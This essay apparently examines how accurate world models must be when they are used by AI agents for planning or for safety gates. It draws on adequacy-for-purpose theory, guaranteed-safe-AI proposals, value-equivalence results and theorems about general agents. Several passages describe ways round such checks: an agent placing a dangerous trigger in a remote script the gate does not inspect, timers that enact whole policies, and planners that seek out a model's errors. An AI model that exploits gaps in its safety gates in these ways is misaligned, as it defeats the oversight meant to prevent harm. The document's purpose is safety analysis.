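# Does a model that must cover every action an AI agent could take have to be correct about everything?

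## The argument and the reply

A world model predicts what happens in an environment when an agent acts in it. The agent may be a robot arm, a program that plays a game or a language model that clicks through websites. The world model may be a set of equations, a hand-written simulator or a neural network trained on recordings. An agent can plan by trying out sequences of actions in a world model and then carrying out the one with the best predicted result. A separate program can also use a world model to check the agent's actions. This check, called a *gate*, predicts the result of each proposed action and then allows or blocks it.

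No world model is a perfect copy of the world, so people have to decide how accurate it needs to be. For models in general, many scientists and philosophers answer that a model is good enough if it serves the purpose for which people use it. A tide table, for example, doesn't need to include the colour of the sea. This standard is harder to apply when the purpose is very wide. An open-ended AI agent, which can write and run code, send messages and spend money, might do almost anything, so a model that must predict the result of whatever the agent does seems to need to be right about almost everything. If so, judging the model by its purpose would still require it to be completely accurate. The main reply is that a safety check has a much narrower purpose, which is to predict whether an action breaks a safety rule.

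### Adequacy for a purpose

*Adequacy-for-purpose* is the view that people should judge a model by whether it suits its purpose. Wendy Parker (2020) gave exact definitions of it in *Model Evaluation*, and she contrasts it with the view that a model's quality depends only on how accurately and completely it represents its target. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, and nearly every model in use would fail a test of overall truth. Talk of "confirming" a model also leads to misplaced trust, because someone who thinks that good results on one task have confirmed the model may rely on it for another task, where its simplifications do damage.

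Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist asks whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and her model leads her to the right answer. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if the same method would often give her wrong answers about other changes in the climate. The stronger definition requires reliability. A model is adequate in a *context of use* if the user is very likely to achieve the purpose in uses of that type. The context covers who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. Parker says the required likelihood can vary with the importance of the purpose. She takes no position on whether the probability is a long-run frequency, a propensity or something else.

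Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level along the US coast when a hurricane is near. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places will pass hazardous levels, fixed in advance, within a 48-hour forecast period. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method in ordinary circumstances: their computers have power, and the climate is like today's. If the model is adequate in this context, the forecasters are very likely to be right about whether the water will pass the mark. They do not need its height to the centimetre. Nor do they need to know which shops will flood, or what would happen if someone built a wall across the harbour next spring. (Parker notes that real surge forecasts may be probabilistic, and that she chose a yes-or-no version for simplicity.)

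An adequate model therefore has to fit the combination of target, user, methodology, circumstances and goal. Very accurate equations can fail to explain anything to a user who cannot find the explanation in them. A simplified model that amplifies the usual errors in its starting data may still work well for forecasters who have a better method of estimating those data. A model can usually be adequate in more than one way. A predictive model, for example, may have only small errors, or it may have large errors that mostly cancel.

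*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows that a model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness for planning. The researchers built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world's state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractors. The researchers added noise to the model's predictions, sometimes on the relevant numbers and sometimes on the distractors. Two of the models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, yet the agent succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. Across 55 models, total error had only a weak rank correlation with success (−0.25), while error on the relevant numbers had a strong one (−0.84). The researchers knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the world and chosen the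 task.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. In the simplest case it consists of *safety predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions on what happens, and an outcome that breaks one is a *violation*. The *verifier* checks the system, or a single output of it, against the specification and produces either a proof that no violation will occur or a bound on the probability of one. Both the proof and the bound depend on the world model. If the model omits the way an action causes harm, the action can be harmful even though the proof contains no error.

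### The collapse argument

Parker does not discuss AI agents, and the argument that follows is an application of her account to a case outside it. Call any action or sequence of actions that the agent could take a *reachable action*, whether or not the modellers foresaw it. The *collapse argument* then has four steps:

1. The purpose of the world model is to predict the result of any reachable action.
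2. For every feature of the world, there is some reachable action whose result depends on that feature.
3. An error about any feature therefore makes the prediction wrong for some reachable action, and defeats the purpose for that action.
4. So a model that is adequate for this purpose must be right about every feature of the world, for every action.

The last line of the argument describes *global correctness*. Someone can accept the argument without rejecting Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view. The purpose still sets the standard, but this purpose requires a perfect copy, which Parker's view was meant to make unnecessary.

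The first premise covers "any reachable action" because the context of use is hard to specify. The Hurricane Center can list its forecasters, their method and their stretch of coast, but the builder of a world model for a general-purpose agent cannot list the tasks people will give the agent, let alone the means it will find to carry them out. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, describes a related difficulty in science. Drawing on microbiome research, she argues that adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good tool of evaluation when some people generate data and others use them. A modeller who does not know what questions the model will have to answer is in much the same position, and requiring the model to cover any reachable action is the cautious response.

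Read literally, the premise that every feature matters to some action is false. The weather on a planet in another galaxy will not change the outcome of anything an agent on Earth does this year. *AI in a vat* (2025), a study of world models for testing AI agents in isolation, argues that such a model need include only the variables that make a difference for the agent's actions, in only as much detail as it takes to simulate them. In principle, a compressed model of this kind could be indistinguishable from a full simulation to any agent, however capable. But the model can leave out less as the agent's reach grows. A change of task can also make a feature matter. In the grid world of Wang and colleagues, one distractor was a colour that had no bearing on the key, the door or the goal. In a second task in the same world, the colour determined which of two goals was the right one, and the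 other goal became a hazard that ended the run. Models with the same total error changed places in the ranking between the two tasks.

The third step also has a gap. Some errors are too small to change any result. In the grid world, noise of less than half a cell disappeared when the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. Parker points out that other errors cancel. Cancellation is much rarer when the model must cover every action, because two errors that offset each other for one action will usually add up for another. Still, if the errors did cancel for every reachable action, no prediction would be wrong and the model would serve its purpose. So the argument establishes a slightly weaker conclusion than the one it states, namely that the model must be right about every difference that some reachable action would reveal. Those differences may be few for a robot in a sealed room,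 but an agent with a web browser and a bank account could reveal so many that the weaker requirement is hardly easier to meet.

### The narrowing reply

Parker suggests that evaluators who cannot tell whether a model is adequate for some purpose look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. For example, researchers who doubt that models can predict the coming century's climate within set margins of error can instead ask whether the models reveal real possibilities. The *narrowing reply* applies the same idea to AI agents. A safety check needs to determine only whether an action's result is a violation, not what the result is.

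Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. It need not be a complete model of the world, predict arbitrary properties, or be precise about the properties it does predict. How much detail is enough depends on the specification and on the system's "context of use", a phrase Parker also uses.

The reply replaces the first premise, and the argument then goes through only with a new version of the second:

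- The purpose of the world model is to predict, for any reachable action, whether its result violates a safety predicate.
- For every feature of the world, there is some reachable action whose status as a violation depends on that feature.

The new claim about features is stronger than the old one. An action's status, meaning whether it is a violation, depends only on its result, so anything that changes the status must also change the result. But the result can change without affecting the status. For example, if the water in a harbour will peak two metres below the hazardous level, a change in the wind that adds ten centimetres won't make the action a violation. To save the collapse argument, someone has to show that every feature can change the status of some action, not just its result.

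The argument that the model must be correct about everything looks hopeless at first for a narrow predicate, such as a water level, but not for a broad one, such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend in complicated ways on diverse facts about the world, so they conclude that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. Such a model would have to cover most of the world.

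Even with a narrow safety predicate, a model may have to be correct about facts that seem unrelated to safety. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action an agent takes in each situation. For example, an agent could operate a flood barrier and read the news, with the single safety predicate that the water in the town stays below the hazardous level. Under the policy "open the barrier at high water if the home team won last night", whether the predicate is violated depends on a football result. Such a policy exists for any fact the agent can look up, so if the agent can take even one dangerous action, every such fact is relevant to safety.

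There are two answers, and both require more than a narrower prediction. The first is a gate that checks each command as it arrives. It doesn't need the football result, because opening the barrier at high water is dangerous whatever the reason. This fails if the agent can put the condition somewhere the gate doesn't check, such as a script on someone else's computer that sends the command later. The second is to block every plan that might open the barrier at high water. The check's only mistakes are then to block plans that would have left the barrier shut.

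### Actions, outcomes and errors

The narrowing reply therefore conflates three ways to narrow a model. A designer can reduce the actions it must cover, the outcomes it must predict or the errors it must avoid. The storm-surge model is narrow in all three ways, which is partly why it is such an easy case.

Its forecasters ask about hurricanes off one coast over the next 48 hours. An agent's designer can similarly restrict the list of commands or how long an approval lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. They also call for a trustworthy backup that can take over when observations contradict the world model. This *fallback* is a simple controller or plan already known to be safe, and it means the modeller doesn't have to predict everything the agent might do later. A bound in one of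 their footnotes shows how much a shorter period helps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

Narrowing the outcomes replaces a full prediction with an answer about the safety predicates, but it doesn't shorten the list of actions. The revised first premise still covers any action, so a model that answers only one yes-or-no question must answer it even for actions nobody thought of. For one class of models, there is a proof that enough demands of a limited kind can force the model to be perfect.

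A yes-or-no check can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* flags a safe action as a violation, and a *miss* passes a violation as safe. The designer of a gate may accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss. Such a designer can use a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, so that it can give false alarms but not misses. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rests much of its case on this idea, and gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without specifying the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly. The world model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each of them.

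This narrowing deals with the football result, but it can cause false alarms. A gate that blocks every action never misses a violation but is useless, so people can work with the agent only if false alarms are rare enough. The model must also be right that it allows for everything that can really happen, which is a claim about the world. A storm surge model that adds two metres to every forecast can be vague about wind and tides, but it is sound only if no surge in the range it covers ever exceeds the original forecast by more than two metres. Somebody has to know that this holds without exception, though that is far less to know than the exact course of every storm.

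### When the agent searches for the errors

Parker's stronger definition requires only that success be very likely across uses of a certain type, which assumes some typical mix of those uses. Given such a mix, a model that is wrong about one action in a million might count as adequate for almost any purpose. Hurricanes supply a typical mix because where they strike doesn't depend on where the surge model is weakest. But an agent that chooses its actions with the help of the model, or that learns what a gate lets through, may seek out the actions the model gets wrong, even if they are only one in a million.

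A planner can be misled by a model's errors even without an adversary. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that use released world models trained on images. One common planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model scores best, samples again around those and repeats. Some of the sequences it keeps do lead to the goal, but others are kept only because the model overrates them, and a longer search can pick up more of these. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the plan's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the model's score for the plan kept improving. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The model's scores were almost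 no help in telling the failed plans from the good ones.

These are small simulated tasks in which a failure is a missed goal, not a violation, but they show that a longer search can lower a reliability figure. In Parker's terms, the target, the goal and the model stayed the same, and only the methodology changed, from a short search to a long one. Keeping each action within the range of the training data was not enough to solve the problem. On the door task, it reduced the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose from 52% to 37%. On a task of moving a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. An extra check that each plan's actions match the movements the model predicts for them helped more, raising success on the door task to 0.76. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based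 Planning* (2025) describes the same problem in planners that adjust their actions step by step to improve the predicted result. These planners push the model into situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large.

There is a general result behind these experiments. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies one way while reality ranks them the other way. If J(π) is the value that policy π really achieves and J′(π) the value the model predicts, this means that for some pair π and π′

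J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

The paper proves that when the agent may use any policy, including policies that change over time, only two kinds of model never rank a pair of policies backwards. One ranks all policies exactly as reality does, and the other gives every policy the same value. (The proof excludes the case where all policies are in reality equally good.) This rules out a useful compromise, in which a model fails to tell some policies apart but never reverses a pair. The result supports the collapse argument for a planner that wants the best policy. It bears less on a gate, because a model can rank two safe policies in the wrong order without letting any violation through. The paper also shows that if the definition ignores small reversals, there is a planning horizon within which a model is safe to use.

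Parker's account can accommodate all this, since the way the agent searches is part of the methodology and the evaluator can include it in the context of use. The surge model would then have to be very likely to succeed when an opponent picks the storms, and to estimate that likelihood, the evaluator needs to know how the opponent picks them. For a particular planner with a fixed number of rounds, a test can provide the estimate, and Tian and colleagues propose one that needs about 50 problems. Nobody can run such a test on an agent that does not exist yet, or on one that changes its methods after deployment. In those cases, "very likely" has no typical mix of uses to refer to, so the modeller must again cover every reachable action, at least for misses.

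## Models that predict only values

A model that covers every action might still need to predict only one thing about each of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have quantified how much of the model this requirement determines. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a model can get wrong while still correctly predicting an agent's future rewards. They were studying planning, but their theorems also apply to safety checks if the reward is chosen suitably.

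### States, actions and values

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent in an environment. At each step, the environment is in one of a list of *states* and the agent takes one of a list of *actions*. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with *transition probability* p(s′|s, a). This probability depends only on s and a, so the state has to include everything else that could affect what happens next, such as the weather or a script waiting on a distant server. Each step also earns a reward, r(s, a). A model specifies every reward and transition probability, and a perfect model has all of them right.

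Here a policy π may also choose at random among several actions. Its *value function* v_π gives, for each state s, the total reward that the agent will collect on average if it starts in s and follows π:

v_π(s) = average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

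A value can be read as the probability of a violation if the reward is 1 in a state where a violation has just happened and 0 in every other state, and counting stops after the first violation. Without discounting, the total reward is then 1 if there is a violation and 0 if there isn't, so its average is the probability of a violation. With discounting, v_π(s) is the probability of a violation before the run ends, if the run has probability γ of continuing after each step. The examples below assume that γ is close enough to 1 for discounting to make no difference.

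The *Bellman update* calculates values by looking one step ahead. It starts from any function v that assigns a number to each state, and it produces a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = average of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

The average is over the actions π might take in s and the states that might follow. Suppose v is a rough guess at the violation probability from each state. An action in a safe state leads with probability 0.2 to a state where the guess is 0.5, and otherwise to a state where the guess is 0. For a policy that takes this action, the update gives the safe state a value of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a planner keeps repeating the update, the result approaches v_π whatever the first guess was. A planner with a good enough model can therefore calculate, without running a policy, how likely it is to cause a violation.

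### All policies and all functions

Grimm and colleagues argue that people should distinguish between models only by the policies and functions to which they will apply them. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to Π and V if their Bellman updates agree:

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where T_π is the update under one model and T̃_π the update under the other. If one of the two is the perfect model, the other may contain errors, but none that affect these updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified but still correct about value.

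The two sets formally state the model's purpose, much like Parker's context of use. The policies describe what the agent might do, and the functions specify what we want to know about the state it ends up in. For example, if a function is 1 for violations and 0 for all other states, its expected value at the next state is the probability of a violation.

As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the perfect model qualifies when the sets include all policies and all functions. If the modeller's range of models does not include the perfect one, perhaps because the neural network is too small, none of those models qualifies.

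If a function is 1 for a single state s′ and 0 for every other state, its average over the next state is p(s′|s, a) under a policy that always takes action a. A model that gets this average right for every s, a and s′ therefore has every transition probability right. When the function is 0 everywhere, only the reward is left in the update, so the model must get the rewards right too.

This is a proved version of the collapse argument, but it requires the model to be right for all functions as well as all policies. The policy requirement is the easier one to meet. If there are ten actions, the model only has to be right for ten policies, each of which always takes a different action. It is then right for every policy, because a policy's one-step update is a weighted average of the updates for single actions. The model has to be perfect because it must also be right for every function. Someone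 who requires a model to predict "the result" of any action is requiring it to answer every possible question about the next state. The narrowing reply still covers every action but requires the model to answer only one question.

### Counting what one safety rule fixes

An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state-action pairs, and the model needs 1,000 transition probabilities for each pair. Each set of 1,000 probabilities adds up to 1, so the last one follows from the other 999. That leaves 9,990,000 free numbers across all pairs. Grimm and colleagues treat the rewards as known in this count, which suits a safety check because the safety predicate already determines which states have a reward of 1.

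Suppose Π contains m policies and V contains k functions, all independent. For functions, this means that none is a weighted sum of the others. For policies, it means that no mixture of the others, even one that varies from state to state, reproduces any of them. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. Among the models that are value equivalent to the perfect one, the number of free numbers is then at most

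|S|(|S||A| − mk).

With ten independent policies, which cover every action, this comes to 10,000,000 − 10,000k.

| Functions the model must get right | k | Free numbers left, at most | Numbers fixed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant function only | 1 | 9,990,000 | 0 |
| The constant and one violation function | 2 | 9,980,000 | 10,000 |
| The constant and 20 violation functions | 21 | 9,790,000 | 200,000 |
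| 1,000 independent functions | 1,000 | 0 | 9,990,000 |

A constant function assigns the same number to every state. Its average is that number whatever the transition probabilities are, so every model gets it right and it fixes nothing. One violation function fixes 10,000 numbers, one for each pair of a state and an action, which is about a tenth of one per cent of the model. Even 20 separate safety rules fix only about 2%. The bound reaches zero only at 1,000 functions. (One function can fix more than 10,000 numbers in special cases. If an action is certain to cause a violation and there is only one violation state, the whole list for that action follows.)

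The choice of violation function matters because a gate that checks only whether the next state is a violation would let a car pull out with failing brakes, since the crash comes later. Grimm and colleagues do not discuss gates, but their definition allows a better function, v(s), the probability of a violation if a fallback takes over in state s. The one-step update then gives the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action once and the fallback handles everything afterwards. This is still a single function, so the count does not change. The model also covers the fallback's own actions, so a planner using it will calculate the fallback's violation probabilities correctly too.

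In this setting, a model can cover every action for one safety rule and be wrong about nearly everything else. But even one of the numbers it must get right, such as the probability that a chatbot's advice does harm, can be very hard to find out. There are also more of these numbers in a larger world. With a million states and ten actions, one violation function fixes ten million numbers, though they make up an even smaller share of the model.

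The figure of 1,000 functions also assumes that an action could lead to any state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer can be enough in simpler worlds. If each action can lead to at most five states, and we know which five, then four randomly chosen reward functions almost always determine the model. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, one function is enough. A randomly chosen reward function almost always gives every state a different value, so the value of the next state identifies that state. The paper uses the finding that few functions can be enough to recover a world model from a trained agent.

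A yes-or-no safety rule, unlike a randomly chosen reward function, treats all safe states alike, and many of them will have the same violation probability. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze with one goal. The best achievable value depends only on the distance to the goal, so two squares at the same distance have the same value. This is a reason to keep safety rules coarse. A score that measured harm in dollars and differed slightly from state to state could determine far more of the model than a rule that only separates safe from unsafe.

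### Right values from wrong models

The 2020 definition tests each policy against every function in V, even functions that are not the value function of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, drop this requirement. A model is *proper value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies if it gives each policy in the set its true value function:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

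where ṽ_π is the value function under the model. The set of functions has disappeared from the definition. For a safety check, the model must give the right violation probability for every policy in the set, from every starting state, and nothing more.

Under this definition, many imperfect models can qualify, even when the set contains all policies. Grimm and colleagues prove this for some environments, but not all. In an extreme example, the real agent has no choice of action and moves around a ring of states, while in the model it never moves. The model has different rewards to compensate, so all its values are correct even though every transition is wrong. A safety check could not use this model, because the model's rewards would have to match the safety predicate.

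In an example from Letcher and colleagues, the rewards are fixed, and a run starts in one state and ends in one of three others, where it stays for good. Whatever the reward function, some shift of probability among the three endings leaves the value of every policy unchanged under every discount factor. Suppose one ending is a violation and the others are a finished job and a cancelled job. A model can be wrong about how often the job is finished and still give the right violation probability for every policy. This is how the narrowing reply should work. The model is wrong only about which of two safe outcomes occurs, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make that difference dangerous.

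Grimm and colleagues also trained such models, in a grid of 104 squares divided into four rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right, goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and earns a reward for reaching one corner. The researchers trained models to match the values of 100,000 randomly generated policies. One model contained many diagonal moves, which are impossible in the real grid, but its errors cancelled out in the values. The match was only approximate, though, and the researchers left the theory of approximate matches for later work.

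If a model is proper value equivalent with respect to all policies, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in reality. For a safety check, this means that the policy with the lowest violation probability in the model also has the lowest in reality. This guarantee still holds if the model is right only about deterministic policies, which never choose at random, but such a model can be wrong about policies that do. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states in which a random policy can move back and forth between two of them and a deterministic one cannot. A model that passed tests on every deterministic policy could therefore still give the wrong violation probability for an agent that acts partly at random, as language models usually do.

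### Learned models and unfamiliar policies

A model trained for overall accuracy may be worse for a narrow purpose than one trained for that purpose. Grimm and colleagues (2020) prove this with a simple model that can set the probability of staying in a state but must divide the rest equally among the other states. Suppose there are three states, and the true probabilities are 0.5 for staying put, 0.1 for a violation and 0.4 for the third state. The best overall fit sets the probability of staying at 0.5 and so gives 0.25 for a violation. A model that sets the probability of staying at 0.8 fits the data worse but gives exactly 0.1 for a violation. In the paper's experiments on small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, models trained on values led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, and the advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

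The best-known example of this approach is MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and Atari games at a high level. It trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not what the next position looks like. Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this training pushes the model towards proper value equivalence for only the policy MuZero is currently following. *VPFlow* (2026), a more recent method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, treats two predicted states as interchangeable if they have the same value for the goal.

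A safety check needs more than that, because it may have to judge a new policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model has trouble evaluating policies it has not seen. This does limited damage during play, because MuZero's search favours moves to which its policy already gives a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. An agent with a different policy may choose other moves. Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the range of policies the model could evaluate by also training it on the values of 128 stored past policies. This improved scores slightly across 57 Atari games, but past versions of one agent are a narrow sample of all policies.

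A model's failure can also be hard to detect from its value errors alone. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, compared five sizes of a published world model on a simulated running task. With the largest model, planning collapsed to a score of 0.9, against 91.5 for the best of the five. Its error in predicting rewards was the highest, but all five errors were small, between 0.028 and 0.091. A measure of how well each model predicted its own later internal states made the failure obvious, at 2.62 for the largest model and 0.28 to 0.91 for the others. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one task and five models, and the same large model did well on four related tasks. Value-based checks also ranked the models correctly once Vakalis divided each error by the normal spread of the quantity in question. Scale matters for safety checks too, because violations are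 usually rare. A model that gives a probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 has a tiny absolute error but underestimates the danger tenfold. In their grid world, Wang and colleagues found that learned models with similar average errors could be systematically wrong about rare events that decided the outcome.

### Features that no value depends on

The 2021 paper gives a sufficient condition for a model to ignore a feature of the world altogether. If each state can be split into two parts, x and y, and no policy in the set has a value that depends on y, then a model can be wrong about y and still be proper value equivalent. In the proof, the model matches reality exactly on x but always moves y to one fixed value. There is one such model for each value that y can take. Grimm and colleagues have in mind features like the background of an image.

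The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it concerns every policy in the set. The colour of a background wall can matter to some policy's value, just as the football result mattered to the flood barrier. So when the set contains all policies, the condition fails for every feature that a policy can read, unless the agent's choices never affect the value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so imperfect models may still get the values right when it fails, as in the example with the finished and cancelled jobs.

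The earlier count helps explain why being right about every policy is so demanding. A gate with a fallback needs only one violation function. For each action in each state, a model that is right about every policy must give the correct average for the value function of every policy that takes that action there. Two policies that behave differently later usually have different value functions, and each independent function fixes another number in the model's prediction of the next state. If there are enough of these functions, they determine the whole prediction.

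### Forecasting a policy and judging an action

A toy example, made up for this report, illustrates the difference. An agent sits in a room with a button that always causes harm when pressed. Each morning the agent looks outside, then either presses the button or leaves it alone. The only safety predicate is that nobody comes to harm. The true chance of rain is 0.3, but the model sets it at 0.9. The model is right about everything else.

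| Policy | True violation probability | Violation probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always press | 1 | 1 |
| Never press | 0 | 0 |
| Press only if it rains | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Press only if it is dry | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the agent could follow only the first two policies, the weather would meet the condition for a feature that a model may ignore, because neither policy's value depends on it. The model is right about both. Under the other two policies, the agent's action depends on the weather, so the condition fails and the model gets both wrong. A safety check that used the model to approve any policy with a violation probability below one half would reject the policy of pressing in the rain (a false alarm) and approve the policy of pressing when it is dry (a miss).

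A gate that judges each action just before the agent takes it does not make these mistakes. Pressing the button causes harm whether it is raining or dry, and the model is right about that, so the gate blocks the action. Looking outside is harmless in itself, and it remains harmless in either weather if the fallback is to leave the button alone. The gate gives the right answer every time, even though its model is badly wrong about rain, because it only has to predict what pressing does, not whether the agent will press.

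Small changes to the example would make the weather matter to the gate too. If the button opened a roof hatch, and harm followed only if it rained overnight, the danger of pressing it would depend on the forecast. The weather would also matter if the agent could set a timer to press the button on the next rainy day. Setting the timer is a single action that puts a whole policy into effect, and the gate would have to forecast that policy when deciding whether to approve the action. Without a fallback, the gate would have no known plan by which to judge what happens after an action, so it would have to predict what the agent will do next or assume the worst. Assuming the worst would mean blocking even a look outside, because the agent could press the button afterwards.

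Forecasting whole policies therefore brings back much of the collapse, but judging single actions does not necessarily do so. One toy example cannot show how often real actions resemble the button rather than the timer. Which kind a gate will face still matters a great deal to a designer, and it depends on whether the gate checks each action while it can still stop the harm and whether a fallback can safely take over afterwards.

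## Models that must serve any goal or any agent

The value-equivalence results apply to a model used to answer a fixed list of questions. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because its users may set it any goal. People who test agents face a similar problem when they want one model that will work for any agent, including those not yet built. An agent that does well on every goal, up to a large enough number of steps, must contain an accurate model of its whole environment. But a model that works for any agent can be tiny if it only has to predict a short list of outcomes.

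### Agents that can pursue any goal

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent agents could do without an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent must learn a model if it is good at a wide enough range of goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work to a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues consider that theorem weak, because under it even a controller that always does the same thing counts as a model.

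The theorem applies to Markov decision processes without rewards that have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent does not choose at random. It can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so the theorem does not cover environments in which a violation is irreversible.

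A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones into a sequence or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by completing a series of operations, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

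Such an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities. Suppose someone wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They give the agent a goal that works like a bet. The agent must return to s a set number of times and take action a each time. Its first action must commit it to one side, either that s′ will follow at most k times or that s′ will follow more than k times. A good agent picks the likelier side, so as k rises from zero, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the expected number of times s′ follows.

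If p is 0.3 and the agent makes ten visits, the chance that s′ follows at most twice is 38%, and the chance that it follows at most three times is 65%. The best agent therefore switches at k = 3. Subtracting a half from k and dividing by the number of visits gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 visits, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The questioner needs to see only the agent's first action for each bet, not its internal workings or how it carries out the goal. Repeating the procedure for every s, a and s′ produces a complete world model.

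A bet with 100 visits has a depth of 201, because each visit adds two simple goals and the first action adds one. If p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that at depth n

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 visits, the error is at most 0.048. If δ is 0.9, meaning the agent may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate, this limit rises to 0.145. With 10,000 visits, the limit falls to 0.0145 even for this agent. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must contain an accurate model even if it usually fails.

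The bound is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and 100 visits the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that a less-than-perfect agent need not learn about some unlikely transitions. An agent could therefore be competent at fairly long goals without knowing at all how often a rare accident happens.

### Testing the procedure

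The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps with goals of depth 200. More experience helped more than longer goals did, since increasing the depth from 10 to 200 only reduced the error to 0.155 for the agents trained on 500 steps.

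At every level of training, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantees about them. The procedure for recovering a model from an agent's choices still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their training steps. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, but the claim that agents without an explicit model also contain one depends on the proof.

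Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that requires only a low average failure rate over the bets, so it covers agents that fail some goals badly and act partly at random. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the wrong side 10% of the time wins with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8, a failure rate of 7.5%. An agent with a low failure rate must therefore rarely pick the wrong side, at least on bets where one side is clearly better. If the average failure rate is low and the goals are long, the recovered probabilities are accurate on average, though individual ones may be far off.

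### Short goals and narrow skills

The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also considered agents that are good only at the shortest goals, which the next state must satisfy. They proved that nothing can be learned about any transition probability from the choices of even the best possible such agent. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, whatever those effects are, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability.

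A gate that looks only one step ahead still needs to know some probabilities. A short-sighted agent compares actions with one another, but a gate has to decide whether one action's violation probability is above some limit. Knowing that another action is worse is not enough to decide that.

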